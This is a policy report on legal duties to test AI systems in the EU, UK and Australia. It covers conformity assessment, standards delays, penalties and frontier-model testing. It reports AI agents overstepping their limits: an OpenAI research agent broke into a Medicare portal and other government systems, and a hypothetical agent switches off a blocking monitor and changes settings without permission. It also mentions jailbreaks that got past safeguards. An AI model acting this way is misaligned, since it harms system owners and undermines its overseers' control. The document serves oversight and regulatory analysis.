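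To run the same test by ethnicity, the company needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The European Parliament and Council addressed this by adding Article 4a. As an exception, it allows providers to use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. Providers must protect the data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. They can already use this permission to prepare.

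The company puts its test plan, logs and signed reports in the technical documentation. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form for this documentation. The company then carries out its own conformity assessment under Annex VI, in which it checks its quality management system, compares the documentation with the act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

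If everything is in order, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity, which formally states that the program meets the requirements and makes the company responsible for meeting them. The company keeps the declaration for ten years, adds the CE mark that also appears on toys and appliances, and registers the program in the EU database. No one outside the company has to look at the tests before employers start using the program.

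If the company later modifies the program substantially, it must repeat the conformity assessment. Updates that it planned and documented at the outset don't count as substantial modifications. The company could therefore retrain the program monthly on new CVs without a new assessment if the original documentation described this, but adding a feature that scores video interviews would probably require one.

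### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, sets out who assesses a system. A notified body is an organisation, often a commercial testing company, that a national authority has approved to assess products.

| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and the other listed uses, except biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
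| Biometric systems on the list | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The provider or a notified body, depending on the product law | 2 August 2028 |

For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public supervisory authority takes the place of the commercial body.

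Under Annex VII of the European Commission's text, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. The body can ask for more evidence or tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It also keeps checking the quality management system after approval. As is common in product law, the provider chooses and pays the notified body, which gives the body some reason not to be too demanding.

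For AI in products, the AI Act builds on assessments that manufacturers already go through. The Digital Omnibus made clear that adding a high-risk AI component doesn't by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product law lets manufacturers assess their own products when they follow harmonised standards, they can still do so only if they also follow standards or Commission specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Notified bodies that already work under the product laws can also assess the AI, provided they apply for designation under the act by 28 January 2028.

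The main weakness is that providers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses, including decisions about jobs and loans. A rejected applicant will rarely know that a program ranked their CV, let alone whether anyone tested the program properly. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these uses, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. It will have little evidence on the first point until the duties have applied for some time.

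### Harmonised standards and why they are late

Articles 9 and 15 specify what a provider must achieve but give little detail on how. Harmonised standards are meant to supply that detail, such as how to measure robustness or document a risk. The standards are voluntary, but, as under Article 55, following them creates a presumption of conformity, so the regulator has to show what is wrong with the system.

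In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management for AI providers. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology rules, lists it as EN 18286, in force since 14 October.

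This standard helps a provider organise its work, but it doesn't say how to test a particular system. The standards most relevant to testing are still drafts:

- The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), went out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after its due date.
- The risk management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), reached the same stage that month.
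- Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, also lists a standard on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision as under development.

In October 2025, the standards bodies decided to speed up their work by skipping the final vote on drafts that win enough support during the comment stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. When the vote is skipped, reviewers' comments go into the next version of the standard, so the first may contain flaws they have already pointed out. The standards bodies also assigned a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee had warned that these shortcuts could undermine consensus.

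After a standard is published, the Commission reviews it against the act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Providers get the presumption of conformity only once a reference to the standard appears in the EU's Official Journal. One draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), covers the logs that AI systems keep and is scheduled for publication on 30 May 2027. That leaves about six months for the Commission's review and for providers to adapt before the first duties apply. Another missed deadline could leave providers with no official guide to some of the requirements.

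### The postponement

The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products a year later. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay that would make the start depend on when standards and other guidance were ready, with a latest possible date for each group. Parliament and the Council turned those latest dates into fixed start dates, so the duties will apply even if standards are still missing.

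ComplexDiscovery (2026) reports that Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and that the Council approved it on 29 June. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first duties would have applied.

In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council attribute the delay mainly to late standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the necessary authorities and assessment systems. Applying the rules on time would have added costs that the legislators considered unjustified. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* likewise describes the purpose as getting standards and guidelines to companies before the requirements apply.

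The changes did not satisfy critics who find the act too demanding. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), a legal commentary, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. This is largely right for the CV-screening company, which must eventually run much the same tests. The move to the Machinery Regulation is a more substantial change for a manufacturer of industrial robots, though its effect depends on rules that the Commission has yet to write.

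The delay also leaves the people these systems assess with less protection. For 16 more months, an employer can buy a CV-screening program whose provider has no duty under the AI Act to test it for bias. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply, but applicants mostly have to find out for themselves that something went wrong.

The gap will last longer for some systems. Under the amended Article 111, a system that is on the market before the duties apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers later copies of the same type and model, so a company that launches a program in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged for years without the required tests. This gives providers a reason to release systems just before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

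### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers "products with digital elements", which means hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, such as baby monitors, routers and accounting programs. It excludes some products that have their own safety rules, including medical devices and cars.

The manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks, design the product to withstand them, and sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must also test and review the product's security regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay, and keep a list of the product's software components. A router manufacturer, for example, might try to break into the router's administration page before launch and after major updates. The technical documentation must include the test reports. Most manufacturers can assess their own products,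 but some, such as those that make firewalls, need an outside body to do it.

If a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must notify a national cyber incident team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available.

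Under the regulation as adopted in October 2024, manufacturers' reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. Their design and testing duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for the listed uses.

A high-risk AI system can fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. To avoid duplicate work, the Digital Omnibus added to the AI Act a rule already in the Cyber Resilience Act. If the system and the manufacturer's processes meet the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers them. The manufacturer still has to test for accuracy and robustness.

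The rule works well for ordinary weaknesses, such as a poorly protected password database. It is less certain to catch a poisoned training set, because the essential requirements apply to all digital products and don't describe attacks on AI in detail. Manufacturers of AI systems should therefore include such attacks in their cybersecurity risk assessment. The CV-screening company may not be able to use the rule. If it offers its program only as a website, the program probably falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act, and the company must show compliance with Article 15 directly.

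### Penalties and national authorities

Article 99 of the AI Act (*Chapter XII*, artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets the maximum fines. A provider that sells a high-risk system without the required tests risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

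For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies. If the CV-screening company has a turnover of €8 million, its maximum fine for missing tests is €240,000. The Digital Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category. The maximum fine for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million is €3 million, down from €15 million under the earlier rule.

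The Cyber Resilience Act has separate fines, of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover for breaches of its essential requirements.

National market surveillance authorities enforce both laws. Under the AI Act, these are often the bodies that already supervise the product or sector, such as financial regulators for banks' credit-scoring systems. The AI Office takes their place for some systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. An authority can demand the provider's documentation and test data and order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall a system. It can also challenge a provider's claim that a listed system is not high-risk.

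Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also request tests. For example, an equality body that suspects a hiring program of discriminating against older applicants can obtain the provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority. If the documents don't settle the question, it can ask that authority to organise a test of the program. Providers cannot be fined for missing tests on high-risk systems before 2 December 2027, because none has a duty to run them until then.

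## United Kingdom: voluntary testing and a narrow cyber security power

No UK law requires a developer to test a frontier model or hand it over for testing. AISI tests models before release with the developers' consent. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give ministers a power to make rules about AI agents that escape human control. As of 5 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law but had not received Royal Assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into an act. On 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a general duty to test frontier models.

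Other British laws already apply to some uses of AI. For example, employers must not discriminate, whether a person or a program ranks the applicants. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called the overall picture "patchy and confused" in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026). Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but nobody coordinates their work. The committee also found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often in a worse position to spot a risk or prevent harm.

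### Testing by agreement

The government set up AISI in November 2023. That month, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but the agreement had no legal force. Typically, a developer gives AISI access to an unreleased model, and AISI's staff run their own tests and report any weaknesses in time for the developer to fix them.

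An early example is the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which AISI and its American counterpart tested in 2024. They examined the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. Publicly known tricks got around the safeguards in most cases. The two institutes, which had no power to delay the model's release, published these results about four weeks after Anthropic released it.

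Models have since become much better at hacking. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two OpenAI tools beat AISI's hardest hacking test in five hours. Once a model can complete the hardest test, that test no longer shows how much more capable the next model is. AISI therefore has to keep building harder tests, and it needs early access to new models to know how hard to make them.

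AISI also sees a risk before release. In a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, it wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence that this speeds up development. Burnham read the passage to MPs on 30 November, according to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* by the Labour MP Byrne (2026). A developer could use a powerful model internally in this way for months, and an arrangement built around release gives AISI no right to examine the model during that time.

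AISI cannot require a developer to provide a model, supply a version without safeguards, or allow more time for testing. If a developer offered four days with a finished chatbot when AISI wanted a month with the underlying model, AISI could only negotiate, accept or decline. It has some bargaining power because its staff can draw on government expertise in weapons and cyber defence that companies lack. But AISI also has a reason to be tactful about the models it has tested, because it needs developers' permission to test future ones.

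In October, Narayan told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess the risks of their own technology. The same day, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the minister urged developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control the risks, but a developer that ignored this would not have broken any law.

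The government is also looking into verification, which means checking a developer's claims about how it built and tested a system. Narayan wants to find out whether British hardware expertise could help. For example, a chip that securely recorded its own workload might let an inspector confirm how much computation a training run used without seeing the model. More details were due in the months after October.

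### The testing law that lapsed

The Labour Party came to power under Keir Starmer in July 2024 with a promise of binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that month, which set out its plans, the new government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers.

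Such a law would have stopped a developer from withdrawing its cooperation. It would have left other questions open, because the voluntary commitments were brief and didn't specify how long testers would have or what would happen after a bad result.

The bill was repeatedly delayed in 2025. Press reports at the time attributed the delays to a dispute over AI and copyright and to ministers' reluctance to diverge from the Trump administration. The plan lapsed in 2026 without becoming law, and Burnham's government has not revived it.

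### The AI clause in the cyber security bill

The government instead added an AI clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already well advanced. The bill updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as energy and water companies, to protect their computer systems. According to UK Parliament's record of its progress, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, ministers introduced the bill in November 2025 and the House of Commons passed it on 16 June 2026. The House of Lords finished examining it in detail, at committee stage, on 3 September.

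None of those debates covered the AI clause, which the government tabled on 19 October. The Lords agreed to it on 26 October, and Smith objected at the time that this was likely to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments in November, but no committee of MPs examined the clause line by line. The bill still had to return to the Lords because the two Houses had not yet agreed on the whole text.

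The clause lets ministers make regulations on the loss of human oversight or control of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. These could provide for inspections, tests and penalties. Testing is not mandatory until ministers make the regulations.

Suppose an energy company uses an agent to install software updates. A monitoring tool keeps blocking the agent's work, so the agent switches the tool off and then changes other settings without permission. Under suitable regulations, an inspector could read the agent's logs and run the same agent in a copy of the company's network to see if it did the same again. The test might show that the company had given the agent too much freedom, or that the model tends to remove obstacles even when told not to, which every other company using the model would want to know.

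This power is much narrower than a duty to test frontier models. The clause would probably not apply if a criminal used a model to write ransomware, because the model would be under its user's control, even though the attack could do more damage than the energy company's agent. Nor would it cover a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon. The EU's duties cover both dangers and require tests before release, whereas the British power is mainly for learning from incidents that have already happened.

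It could still cover some events that cause no damage. Narayan said in October that the government was considering how organisations could identify and report near misses. If the engineers had stopped the agent before it changed any settings, other companies could have learned as much from the attempt as from a real failure.

The clause leaves the practical details to secondary legislation, which would need to settle:

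- how much control people must lose before the rules apply, and whether near misses count
- which organisations have to allow inspections or run tests
- who carries out the tests, and to what standard
- how large the penalties are

Parliament can normally accept or reject such regulations but not amend them, so the industry consultation that Telecompaper expects may matter more to developers than the remaining debates on the bill.

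### Whether the bill covers model developers

Some peers doubted that the bill covered AI models even before the government tabled its clause. In August, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's existing definition of a digital service, which covers online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing. According to their note in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* amendment papers, they wanted to find out whether the definition included generative AI models, such as large language models and agents.

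Smith argues that developers could come in by another route. If an energy company or data centre uses a model, the developer could count as a "critical supplier". The UK government confirms in a factsheet that regulators will be able to designate such suppliers, which must then meet cyber security requirements. Designation is a decision about a particular company, however, and under the bill as introduced a regulator can make it only if four conditions hold:

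1. The company supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the regime already covers.
2. It relies on network and information systems to do so.
3. An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the essential or digital service.
4. The disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life in the UK.

These conditions lead to different results for different developers.

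| Developer | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Runs a large cloud service as well as building models, as Google and Microsoft do | Already in the regime, but as a cloud provider |
| Sells an energy company direct access to its model | A regulator could designate it if an incident could seriously disrupt the energy supply |
| Built a model that the energy company uses only through another firm's product | Hard to designate, unless the regime also covers the firm in between |
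| Published a model's weights, which the energy company downloaded and runs itself | Very hard to designate, because the energy company doesn't depend on the developer's systems |

Smith is therefore right that the regime could cover a frontier developer. But the conditions give little support to the suggestion that it could easily cover the developer of an open-weight model, because a developer doesn't become a critical supplier merely by building a model that someone in Britain uses.

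A developer based abroad would not be exempt, because the regime applies to organisations that provide relevant services in the UK wherever they are established, as the law firm Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains. However, a penalty would be harder to collect from a company with no British office or assets.

Even a designated developer would not automatically have to test its model. Ordinary designation concerns the security of the systems a supplier uses to deliver its service. A developer could protect its servers very well and still supply an agent that ignores instructions. Only regulations under the AI clause could require tests of the agent's behaviour, and they would have to name developers among the organisations they bind.

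### The case for a legal duty

On 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, published a list of ten gaps in British law on AI. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls for a legal right of access to models and for developers to provide safety evidence before release. The committee, chaired by Byrne, has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. The government does not have to adopt its recommendations.

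| Gap the committee identified | Position in the UK on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definition of harms and acceptable risks | No legal definition for frontier models |
| Statutory powers for model access | AISI depends on agreements |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Voluntary tests by AISI; early work on verification |
| Controls on internal deployment, training and containment | No specific duty |
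| Safety evidence before release | No specific duty |
| Mandatory incident reporting | The cyber security bill would cover regulated organisations, but not developers in general |
| Power to stop | No power specific to frontier models |
| Stronger safeguards for irreversible release | No specific duty for open-weight models |
| Liability and redress | General law |
| Protection for whistleblowers | General employment law |

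The two recommendations on testing work best together. If developers had to provide evidence and AISI also had access, its staff could read the developer's results, repeat the most important tests and spend the rest of their time on risks the developer had missed. Without access, AISI would have to take the developer's account of the tests on trust. If it had access but no evidence, its staff would have to look for problems from scratch, perhaps with only days before release.

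The first gap affects all the others, because a developer can't show that a risk is acceptable until someone has defined what is acceptable. Defining it will be difficult. The government has interpreted AI safety as preventing and mitigating accidental or deliberate harms from AI, but Rough (2026) points out in *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, that experts disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

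The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee makes an economic argument for regulation. It says that Britain will benefit from AI only if people use it widely, that they won't use what they don't trust, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. It mentions agents that broke out of test environments and gained access to government systems. One serious accident could plausibly put people off AI for years. But it doesn't follow that tests required by law would prevent more accidents than the voluntary tests AISI already runs. Mandatory tests would have the clearest advantage with developers that refuse to cooperate or offer too little access.

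Burnham was receptive when Byrne questioned him on 30 November, and called for "a new conversation about AI". Byrne wrote that the prime minister had picked up many of the principles in the committee's report, though Byrne chairs the committee and has an interest in saying so. In the same period, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for testing before release to become the norm. Such a norm could come from an international agreement or companies' habits rather than a law, so her speech is weaker support for legislation than the committee's report.

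### Would a duty cost Britain access to models?

Reynolds gave the government's main objection on the BBC on 6 December. According to Constantin, the business secretary said that legally requiring independent testing before release would be counter-productive, because Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. Reynolds also said that no country could pass such a law on its own. In this view, proposing rules with no companies to regulate is as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

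The argument starts from Britain's dependence on foreign companies. The UK has no frontier developer of its own, as Smith notes, so its businesses and government rely on American and Chinese models. Narayan reports that officials in two pilot programmes used AI to find and fix 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 government departments. Attackers can use the same models to look for the same weaknesses, so a delay of even a few weeks could matter.

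Reynolds's claim about a single country is too strong if taken literally, because China and South Korea have national duties in force and Australia has announced that it will legislate. Reynolds presumably meant that a British law would not work unless other countries had similar ones. Byrne answers, as Constantin also reports, that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), provides the best available data on release delays. It compares when companies released models in the United States, the EU and the UK. Relative to the US, companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The analysis covered 375 large language models, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

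Euronews reports that the researchers looked at 68 delays and non-releases and judged regulation to be the main cause of 56 (82%). The 68 cases appear to combine both markets, because the two percentages correspond to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK, so the UK share could differ from 82%. If all 12 of the other cases were British, regulation would be the main cause of about 14 of the 26 UK cases, or roughly 4% of all releases. If none were, it would be the main cause of all 26, or 7%.

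Smith cites the 7% as evidence that regulation already delays British access, and this is largely fair. But Figueiredo reports that most of the regulatory delays came from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in a similar form after leaving the EU. None of the UK's delays can have come from a duty to test frontier models, because the UK had no such duty during the study.

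The EU offers a closer comparison, and the researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays there. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Commission could not enforce the act's testing duties for frontier models until more than a month after the study came out. Companies may behave differently now that they can be fined.

The study also relies on the researchers' judgement of why a model arrived late, because release dates show only the delay. Companies that want lighter rules have an incentive to blame delays on regulation. The study's simple count gives a minor model the same weight as a company's best one. The best models matter most to Reynolds's argument, and GovAI found that Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

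The EU did have to wait for one such model, Claude 3 Opus, whose web app arrived 71 days after its American release, though European developers could build applications on the model from the same day as Americans. Much of the overall figure may reflect the choices of a few companies. Meta delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in the UK, around twice the average. Delays have generally become less common, which GovAI suggests may be because companies now have more experienced compliance teams.

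**AISI's early access.** The study covers only public releases, so it doesn't show how regulation would affect AISI's access before release. Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. This worry is more convincing than the worry about losing public releases. A company rarely gives up paying customers over a manageable cost, but it gives AISI early access largely out of goodwill. If a law turned AISI into an inspector, developers might share only what the law required and have their lawyers check every answer.

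A law could partly make up for that by giving AISI a right to the access it now has to request. The right would be hard to enforce against a developer willing to launch late in Britain or not at all, and the British market is much smaller than the EU's. The American government might also object to foreign officials demanding access to its companies' unreleased models. Narayan's account of the October talks, which involved Washington as well as the developers, suggests that American officials already have some influence over what AISI sees.

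The more extra work a law creates, the more it would deter developers. Under a British duty, developers could, for example, submit the safety report they already prepare for the EU's AI Office, and the only addition would be a right for AISI to test the model. Most of the leading American developers have signed the EU's code of practice, so this would add little work for them. A separate British procedure with its own tests and deadlines would give them a stronger reason to release their models in Britain last.

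## Australia: from abandoned guardrails to proposed duties for frontier developers

As of 5 December 2026, no Australian law requires a developer to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities or to let anyone else do so. The government announced on 10 November that it would introduce such a duty and set up a regulator to enforce it. The government plans to legislate in early 2027.

An earlier proposal, from September 2024, would have covered far more systems, including everyday software for hiring and lending. The government dropped it in December 2025. Less than a year later, after an OpenAI agent got into a government website, the government returned to the idea of required testing, but only for frontier developers.

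### The 2024 guardrails

Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The Australian Government (2024) gave the public four weeks, until 4 October, to comment. AMTIL, a manufacturing industry body, reports in *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* that the proposals paper contained a definition of high-risk AI, ten guardrails and three options for making them law.

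A system could be high-risk because of its use, for instance if that use might seriously affect people's rights, health or safety. Advanced general-purpose models also counted as high-risk, because nobody can foresee all their uses.

The fourth guardrail would have required organisations to test their models and systems, and monitor them once in use. The tenth would have required a conformity assessment to show that they complied with the other guardrails. The developer, an outside body or a regulator could have carried out the assessment.

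Suppose a hospital bought a program that sets the order in which doctors see emergency patients. The developer would have had to measure how often the program underrated urgent cases, and the hospital would have had to keep checking its performance on real patients. A regulator or a patient's lawyer could then have inspected the conformity assessment.

The three legal options were to add the guardrails to existing laws, to pass a framework law that other laws would refer to, or to pass a standalone AI act. Under the first option, the existing health regulators would probably have supervised the hospital's program. A standalone act could have given the job to a single AI regulator.

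### The change of course in 2025

Husic had wanted an enforceable AI act. According to The Nightly's *Anthony Albanese vows to protect Australian creatives from having work ripped off*, he met resistance and later lost his portfolio and his Cabinet seat. In August 2025, the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing the guardrails until the government had looked for gaps in existing law.

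The government went further than pausing the ten guardrails and left them out of its National AI Plan, which relies on existing laws. The plan was released on 2 December 2025, according to the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the plan's safety chapter, the government promised to "introduce targeted laws where needed" and to keep protections proportionate to the risk.

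There was a reasonable case for abandoning the guardrails. Australian law already covers medical devices, discrimination and misleading claims, whether or not a product contains AI, and a second set of rules could have duplicated much of it. But many of these laws apply only after someone has been harmed. A general testing duty would have required companies to look for problems before anyone was harmed, including in products that need no approval before sale.

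### Standards for data centres and AI training

In July 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced "Australian Standards for AI", which were mainly about infrastructure. In the media release, *AI in Australia's interests*, the government promised rules on the energy and water that large data centres use, and protection for artists whose work developers want for training. An Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate the work.

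The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) published a consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), in September. The first proposals cover data centres of 30 megawatts or more and would set safety conditions, including incident reporting, for frontier AI training (Neely, *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, 2026).

Conditions on training in Australia would not bind a developer that trained its model elsewhere, such as in Texas, even if it sold the model to millions of Australians. The government was also trying to attract the companies it wanted to regulate. In the consultation paper, PM&C described data centre investment as too important for Australia to forgo.

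### The Medicare portal incident

When Albanese made his announcement in July, an AI agent had already got into an Australian government system. The government didn't know, and apparently neither did OpenAI's security team. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency that publishes health statistics. It then gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data.

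| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
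| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a vulnerability |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute |

OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or other personal information. Albanese called the direct consequences minor but the incident unacceptable. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the agent had also accessed three other systems. OpenAI apologised publicly on 29 September.

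OpenAI was using the agent internally, so a testing duty tied to a product launch might never have applied. The agent was probably in a training or evaluation run, since the company found the incident in its records of those runs. If so, training or testing a model can cause harm unless the developer keeps the model away from real systems.

In a July speech, Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, took comfort that testers were finding dangerous behaviours "before they can be discovered in the wild". The Medicare agent had already been in the wild a month before the speech. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record what had happened and another four to tell the Australian government.

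### The rapid review

Albanese commissioned a rapid review in September. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led it with several other agencies, including Services Australia, so the government was partly reviewing its own conduct. The government released the 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, but at first withheld the report itself. Albanese suggested the reason was national security, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

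PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also faulted the government, whose procedures suited malicious cyber attacks but not a new kind of incident in which nobody had intended an attack. The department expects more such incidents.

The executive summary calls for regulation that gives developers as strong an incentive to make models safe as competition gives them to make models more capable, but it doesn't propose specific tests. The duty to allow independent evaluation comes from the separate plan that Albanese announced on the same day.

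**Reporting.** The third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", for example when a model misbehaves or an agent causes a cyber incident. The fourth is to explore ways of encouraging prompt reports, including of near misses. One option is to protect companies that report, as Australia's "limited use" rules do for cyber incidents by restricting how officials can use what a company tells them. Without such protection, a company's lawyers might advise it to report as little as the law allows.

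A reporting duty would also need a suitable recipient. OpenAI emailed a public inbox in the middle of the night, and the agencies responsible for national cyber security and AI safety heard about it more than a week later. A reporting deadline for the developer would not have shortened that delay.

**Criminal penalties.** The eighth recommendation would have the Attorney-General's Department consider two reforms, which the government could combine. The first is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", which might apply to a developer that repeatedly hid incidents from the regulator. The second is a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model causes harm that the company didn't take reasonable steps to prevent.

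The second offence could indirectly require developers to test their systems. A developer that had never checked whether its agents break into websites would struggle to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable steps. Australia has used this approach against foreign bribery since 2024. A company can be guilty if an associate pays a bribe for the company's benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this.

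Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". This addresses a legal difficulty, because many offences depend on what a person intended or knew, and OpenAI says the incident was unintentional. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that the company will not face criminal penalties over the incident.

Accepting the recommendations did not change the law. They call for officials to consider reporting rules, but they create no duty and set no start date (EconoTimes, *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks*, 2026).

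### The six proposed duties

The plan for frontier developers is more definite and consists of six duties, which Bot Mutiny lists from the Guardian's report. Albanese didn't answer directly when a journalist asked whether the June incident would have breached the new laws. The answer probably depends on the duty.

| Proposed duty | What it might have changed in the Medicare case |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at all stages of development and deployment | Potentially the most, because limits on what the internal agent could reach online might have stopped it |
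| Identify and manage serious risks from models | Something, if OpenAI had foreseen that an agent with a harmless research task might break into a website |
| Rapidly notify the government of incidents | The four-week wait between OpenAI's internal record and its email, but not the eight weeks before that |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Something, but only if evaluators could test internal models without the usual safeguards |
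| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Little directly, though outsiders could have compared OpenAI's conduct with its promises |
| Respond to updated standards and rules as technology changes | Nothing at the time, though the government could have turned the lessons into rules for all developers |

The phrase "all stages of development and deployment" could bring internal models into the law, but it applies only to security controls. If the duty to allow evaluation starts at release, the Australian government will have no more right to test a model like the one in the Medicare case than it had in June.

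None of the six duties expressly requires developers to run their own tests, though they would probably need to do so to identify serious risks. Most of the duties resemble what signatories of the EU's Code of Practice already do, so Australia could limit the extra work by accepting the same documents.

Reports differ on how firm the plan is. Xinhua reported that the standards "will" require independent evaluation, security controls and incident notification. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian reported that the government would "consider" the six obligations. Until there is a bill, any of them could change or be dropped.

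### What the government has yet to decide

The government still has to turn its vague description of frontier AI companies into a legal definition. It's also unclear whether a frontier company would owe the same duties for a small translation model as for its best agent, because the announcement was about companies, not models.

The law would apply to companies "operating in Australia". This would presumably include OpenAI, which has customers there. It might not include a foreign laboratory that sells nothing in Australia, even though its agents could reach an Australian server just as easily.

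Officials said the Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age. They left open whether private evaluators could do some of the work, who would pay, and how much time and access evaluators would get.

If the institute tested a model three weeks before release and found that it could break into a simulated hospital network, the law might let the regulator block the release until the developer fixed the problem. Or it might only require the developer to give the institute access to the model, and let the developer decide whether to release it. Even then, the regulator could have some power, because a developer that ignored the finding might be breaching its duty to manage serious risks.

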